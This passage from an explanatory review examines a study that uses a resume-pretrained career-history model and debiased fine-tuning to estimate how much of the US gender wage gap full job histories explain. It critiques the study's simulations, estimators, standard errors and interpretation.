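All three methods beat wage-only fine-tuning on average over the 27 settings, and the improvement was largest when wages and gender depended on the same features. The paper calls the improvement consistent, which is a little too strong, because multi-task fine-tuning did worse than wage-only fine-tuning in four settings and projection fine-tuning did worse in two. None of those settings had shared features. Difference-based fine-tuning did better in every setting, though once by only 0.004. Results varied a lot between datasets, so small differences mean little. The metric was a moderately good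 guide when all the features were shared and almost useless when none were.

Two choices in the simulation favor the new methods. First, each shared feature has the same weight in the formula for gender as in the formula for wages. When all the features are shared, one weighted sum determines both the odds that a worker is a woman and, apart from the gap itself, the worker's expected wage. Predicting gender is then almost the same task as predicting wages, which is unlikely to be true of real careers. Second, the simulated gap is the same for every history, so difference-based fine-tuning only has to learn one number. A harder test would let the gap vary between careers.

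The experiments also use a simpler estimator than the theorem does. This "outcome-only" estimator averages the predicted gap over all women without correcting it with the propensity model. AIPW did slightly worse in the simulations, and the authors note that it can be unstable when propensities are hard to estimate. For example, a man with an estimated propensity of 0.98 gets a weight of 49, but an estimate of 0.99 would give him a weight of 99.

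The researchers also use the outcome-only estimator for their main wage gap estimates, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover those results. They didn't calculate AIPW estimates for difference-based fine-tuning. According to a summary quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Using AI to explain the gender wage gap* (2025), the work offers "more accurate and less biased estimates". The evidence for less bias comes mainly from these simulations.

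### From wage gaps to causal effects

The authors say that their methods also apply to causal questions. For example, to estimate how much a training program raised its participants' pay, researchers could use the same formulas with participants in place of women and non-participants in place of men. The unexplained gap would then be the average effect of the program on those who took part. The appendix first proves the theorem for an average treatment effect and then adapts it to the wage gap.

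The mathematics carries over to causal estimates, but they also require unconfoundedness, the assumption that among people with the same recorded history, who joined the program is as good as random. If motivated workers were more likely both to join and to get raises, and nothing in their job histories reflected this, even a perfect representation of those histories would give the wrong effect. Debiased fine-tuning can only preserve information already in the data. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a wage decomposition doesn't need to assume there are no such unrecorded differences, because it only measures how much of the gap the recorded characteristics account for.

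The simulations can also be read as a test of causal estimation in which unconfoundedness holds by design, but the paper doesn't apply the method to a real causal question. One useful test would be to estimate the effect of a program that researchers have studied in a randomized trial, and compare the estimate with the trial's result.

### Other work on machine-learned variables

Other econometricians have found similar problems when researchers treat a model's output as ordinary data. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) studied the common two-step approach of measuring something with one model and then putting the measurements into a regression. For example, economists measure economic policy uncertainty by the share of newspaper articles that contain certain terms. If a tenth of the variance in that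 measure is noise, a simple regression understates the effect of policy uncertainty by a tenth. They found that confidence intervals from the two-step approach have about the right width but the wrong center. When they reanalyzed data on wages and remote work in job advertisements, most of the two-step estimates fell outside the corrected intervals.

Battaglia and colleagues propose either estimating the bias and subtracting it or estimating the measurements and the regression together. Debiased fine-tuning is closer to the second approach, because it adjusts the representation to improve the wage gap estimate. Researchers can't subtract the bias for career histories because they can't estimate it. The errors also have different sources. The newspaper measure is a noisy estimate of something nobody observes. With career histories, the survey records the worker's jobs, and the error arises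 because the model discards part of that record.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish prediction from estimation. For prediction, they require that the model's training data doesn't overlap with its test data. For estimation, they say researchers need a validation sample, a small set of cases measured by a trusted but expensive method, such as having an expert read each text. This sample can be used to correct the model's errors in the rest of the data. They found that without one, the choice of model or the wording of a prompt could change the size and even the sign of an estimate. They kept this advice in a version dated December 2025.

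The wage gap has no obvious validation sample. An expert can label a news article correctly by reading it, but can't learn from one woman's career history what men with the same history earn on average. Researchers could partially check the method using administrative records that cover millions of workers, by applying it to a survey-sized sample of the records and comparing its results for common career paths with the actual averages in the full records. But as Vafa and colleagues note, researchers in the United States generally don't have access to such records.

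## What full career histories explain of the gender wage gap

Women in the PSID earn 77.5 percent of what men earn per hour. Adjusting for the summaries of work history that economists normally use raises the figure to 88.6 percent. Vafa and colleagues adjusted for full career histories instead, using their three methods of debiased fine-tuning, and the figure rose to between 90.4 and 93.4 percent, depending on the method.

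### Predicting pay and gender

The 91,391 PSID observations come from 19 surveys between 1990 and 2019. The researchers converted hourly wages to 2015 dollars and left out the self-employed, whose labor income is hard to measure. Job histories start in 1979, when the PSID began asking women about their employment status, and the median history has 13 entries. People without a listed occupation get one of seven other labels, such as "unemployed", "student" or "homemaker", so CAREER treats a year as a homemaker as another step in the career.

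The model is the small version of CAREER, and the researchers tested it on data left out of training. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in log wages that a model predicts. The pseudo-R² for gender is a similar score, where 0 means the model does no better than a coin toss and 1 means it predicts gender with perfect certainty. LASSO is a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients toward zero.

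| Model | Wage R² | Gender pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, 21 occupation groups | 0.428 | 0.137 |
| LASSO, 330 occupations | 0.455 | 0.314 |
| CAREER, current job only | 0.454 | 0.307 |
| CAREER, current job and past work status | 0.467 | 0.309 |
| CAREER, full history, no pretraining | 0.462 | 0.424 |
| CAREER, full history, fine-tuned on wages | 0.515 | 0.510 |
| CAREER, multi-task fine-tuning | 0.468 | 0.514 |
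| CAREER, projection fine-tuning | 0.503 | 0.513 |

CAREER's advantage over LASSO comes from the specific jobs people have held. Given only the current job, it does no better than LASSO, and knowing when people were out of work adds little. CAREER improves on LASSO more in predicting gender than in predicting wages. Its pseudo-R² of 0.51 for gender means it typically assigns a probability of about 71 percent to a worker's actual gender, compared with 62 percent for LASSO.

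Almost all of the gain in wage prediction depends on pretraining with resumes, since CAREER scores only 0.462 without it. Pretraining mattered less in the 2023 conference version by Vafa and colleagues, where LASSO scored 0.456, CAREER without resumes 0.491 and CAREER with resumes 0.527. Resumes mattered more when the researchers trained on one survey year at a time. CAREER without resumes then did worse than LASSO in five of seven years, while CAREER with resumes had 8 to 13 percent less squared error than LASSO in every year.

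Multi-task fine-tuning lowers CAREER's score for predicting wages from 0.515 to 0.468, which removes nearly four fifths of its lead over LASSO, though Athey, Vafa and Blei say that debiased fine-tuning worsens wage predictions slightly.

### The estimates

The main results use the outcome-only estimator. A lower score on the R-learner metric is better.

| Adjustment | Wage ratio | Share of log gap explained | R-learner metric |
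|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | | |
| Summaries, linear regression | 88.6% | 53% | 0.1841 |
| Full history, projection | 90.4% | 60% | 0.1833 |
| Full history, multi-task | 90.7% | 62% | 0.1835 |
| Full history, difference-based | 93.4% | 73% | 0.1829 |

The paper doesn't report what share of the gap is explained, but this can be calculated from its wage ratios. The log of 0.775 is −0.255 and the log of 0.886 is −0.121, so the summaries leave 0.121 / 0.255, or about 47 percent, of the gap unexplained. By the same calculation, full histories explain between 17 and 44 percent of that unexplained part. If comparable men earn $30 an hour, women earn $26.58 according to the regression, $27.12 according to projection fine-tuning and $28.02 according to difference-based fine-tuning.

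The comparison with 88.6 percent is a little unfair to the older approach. That regression uses only 21 occupation groups, while CAREER is given a worker's current job as one of 330 occupations. Some of the improvement could come from this more precise information about the current job.

The 2023 version compares CAREER more fairly, with a LASSO regression that also uses the 330 occupations. For 1995 to 2018, LASSO explained 54 percent of the gap and CAREER explained 65 percent. In LASSO, occupation accounted for 22 percent of the gap, work experience for 18 percent and industry for 13 percent. In CAREER, the history representation accounted for 45 percent, and the separate contributions of occupation and experience fell to 3 and 7 percent. The standard variables therefore already explained much of what history explains.

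The regression benchmark also depends on how researchers estimate it. To compare their data with Blau and Kahn's, Vafa and colleagues ran the summary regression on single years, without trimming the sample or holding out data. The adjusted ratios were 90.4 percent for 1989, 91.5 percent for 1998 and 92.1 percent for 2010. These are close to the full-history results for all years combined, so 88.6 percent is not a fixed limit on what summaries can explain.

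### How certain the numbers are

Marginal Revolution called the paper "real progress on the methodological front". The published standard errors overstate the precision of its estimates. The standard error of each adjusted ratio is about 0.001, smaller than the 0.004 for the unadjusted ratio, even though the adjusted ratios require far more estimation. These standard errors are small because the researchers kept each trained model fixed when they resampled the data. The outcome-only estimator averages the model's predictions without using the reported wages again, so resampling changes only which women are in the average.

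AIPW, the estimator that corrects the wage model's errors, does use the reported wages. It gives ratios of 86.8 percent for the regression, 90.2 percent for multi-task fine-tuning and 90.0 percent for projection, with standard errors of 1.7, 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points. For projection, the 95 percent interval is about 88.4 to 91.6 percent. These standard errors leave out the uncertainty from training, because the researchers didn't retrain the models on each new sample.

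Athey, Vafa and Blei prefer the difference-based estimate of 93.4 percent because it has the best R-learner score, and they use that method for the rest of their analysis. Its score is better than those of the regression and multi-task fine-tuning by a statistically significant margin. It is better than projection's by only 0.00036, with a standard error of 0.00025, so there isn't clear evidence for 93.4 percent over projection's estimate of 90.4 percent.

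The metric is also poorly suited to choosing between two averages. Suppose one method had the right gap for everyone and another was off by 0.033 log points, the distance between these two estimates. If the models of pay and gender were correct, the second method's score would be worse by

average of e(1 − e) × 0.033²

where e is the propensity. Since e(1 − e) is never more than 1/4, the penalty would be at most about 0.0003. The observed difference is slightly larger, so some of it must come from chance or from how the methods vary the gap between workers.

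Accurate gender predictions also make it harder to find comparable men and women, and if a representation identified everyone's gender perfectly, there would be none. Dropping workers whose predicted probability of being a woman is below 0.01 or above 0.99 removes 16 percent of the observations and leaves 77,098. In the 2023 version, the same limits removed only 1.4 percent.

Stricter limits barely change the full-history results. With cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95, which remove 41 percent of the observations, the difference-based ratio is still 93.4 percent and the projection ratio is 90.6 percent. The estimates only describe people in careers that both women and men follow, so they can't show how men would be paid in careers that are almost entirely female.

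Using men's wages as the reference adds further uncertainty. In 2023, Vafa and colleagues planned to repeat the analysis with women's wages, but the 2025 preprint reports results only with men's. Other researchers are studying the choice of reference and the problem of limited overlap. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) mentions both in its subtitle, and according to the subtitle of *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), the choice of reference group "can reverse conclusions".

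### Differences by period, age and occupation

In 1990–1995, full histories add the least to what the summaries explain of the gap, and in 2014–2019 they add the most. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect a real change in how pay is set, or just the longer histories available in later surveys.

The 2023 results give some reason to doubt that longer histories are the whole explanation. In 1989–1994, history explained almost no additional part of the gap, yet CAREER's squared error in predicting wages was 14 percent lower than LASSO's. In 2014–2018, when history explained more of the gap, CAREER's error was 13 percent lower. Early histories therefore contained plenty of information about pay, but it may have mostly distinguished well-paid from badly paid workers of the same gender.

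In 2014–2019, adjusting for career history hardly changes the gender wage ratio for workers aged 25 to 34, but history explains more of the gap at older ages. By occupation, it explains the most in healthcare jobs other than physician and the least in computer-related jobs.

### How the gap changes over a career

The 2023 version also followed the same people over 12 years, including only those who worked full time at both ends. Vafa and colleagues split the change in the explained gap into the effect of where people start and the effect of the moves they make. Let V(start, moves) be average pay at the end of the period, at men's wage rates, for people with one gender's starting characteristics and one gender's pattern of moves. Then

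effect of moves = V(women's start, women's moves) − V(women's start, men's moves)

effect of start = V(women's start, men's moves) − V(men's start, men's moves) − explained gap at the start

In the paper's example, 80 percent of men and 50 percent of women start in high-paying jobs, and half of the remaining men and half of the remaining women later move into one. The shares become 90 and 75 percent, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. Men and women in low-paying jobs moved up at the same rate, but the women's share rose more because more of them started in those jobs.

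The actual results, in log points, were as follows. A minus sign in the last four rows means that the gap widened.

| | Aged 25–35 at the start | Aged 40–50 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | −0.196 | −0.362 |
| Gap 12 years later | −0.244 | −0.310 |
| Total change | −0.049 | +0.052 |
| Effect of different job moves | −0.094 | −0.023 |
| Effect of different starting histories | +0.057 | +0.038 |
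| Everything else | −0.012 | +0.037 |

For the younger group, women's pay fell from about 82 to 78 percent of men's. Starting histories alone would have narrowed the gap, but women moved into lower-paid careers than men with similar starting histories. Time out of work accounts for only part of this. When the researchers hid past occupations and kept only whether people had worked, the effect of different moves fell from 0.094 to 0.057.

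The gap widened most among young workers who started in the best-paid quarter of occupations, from 0.133 to 0.228. For the older group, the total gap narrowed, but the two history effects are too imprecise to show much about why, since both are smaller than twice their standard errors.

### The careers that summaries miss

To find out what the representations capture, Vafa and colleagues used them to divide the workers in each of 21 broad occupations into 15 clusters with similar careers. They then used a regression tree to pick, one at a time, the clusters that best predicted the LASSO wage model's errors.

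Several of the top clusters separate managers by their previous jobs. One contains managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians. They are 82 percent men and earn more than other managers. Another contains managers who used to be secretaries or bookkeepers, 79 percent of whom are women.

The authors offer two explanations for the engineers' higher pay. Former engineers may have skills that other managers lack, or they may now be doing a different job from other managers. The occupation codes have no category for engineering managers, so a worker's past may simply indicate what their current job is.

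An experiment in the 2023 version supports the second explanation. For each worker, Vafa and colleagues found the 100 workers with the most similar representations. If more than half of them had the same current job, and it differed from the one listed for the original worker, the researchers replaced the listed job with it. For example, one person was listed as a detective in every earlier entry and then as a construction inspector, which the method changed back to detective.

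This affected 8,740 of 90,074 observations. Among them, LASSO's R² rose from 0.368 to 0.407 when it was trained on the replaced jobs. Some of these people may really have changed occupation, but the result suggests that career history has explanatory power partly because it gives a more accurate measure of the current job.

The first 15 clusters raise R² from 0.455 to about 0.457, while CAREER reaches 0.515, so they account for roughly 4 percent of CAREER's advantage. Even all the clusters don't match CAREER, partly because they treat everyone in a cluster as having the same career. The tree also selected clusters by how well they predict wages, so their ranking doesn't show how much each one contributes to the gender gap. The former engineers and secretaries are plausible examples of what the summaries miss, but most of what the model learned remains uninterpreted.

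### When careers reflect inequality

An important objection to adjusting for career history is that past discrimination and unequal care duties can shape women's careers, and the decomposition counts the resulting loss of pay as "explained."

Barriers in hiring are well documented. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research in which women received fewer callbacks than men with equivalent resumes. Controlling for a more detailed career history can hide more of the effects of such barriers, because the history records more of the consequences of earlier treatment. For instance, CAREER's "homemaker" label lets the model count the lower pay that follows years of unpaid care as explained. The sample also leaves out people who worked fewer than 26 weeks, so it misses many who were kept out of work by care duties.

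The unexplained gap may also include differences between employers. The researchers had no detailed information about firms, so they could not fully account for people with the same sequence of occupations working for very different firms. In 2016, David Card, Ana Rute Cardoso and Patrick Kline used Portuguese data on workers and firms to separate the effect of which firms people work for from the effect of bargaining over pay.

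Vafa, Athey and Blei think a descriptive estimate can still guide policy. They suggest looking at mentoring and promotion within firms, and at family support, if differences between men's and women's job moves widen the gap early in their careers. Their results for younger workers point to that stage. But a woman whose employer refused her a promotion and a woman who turned one down can have the same sequence of jobs, so choosing between these policies would require other evidence.
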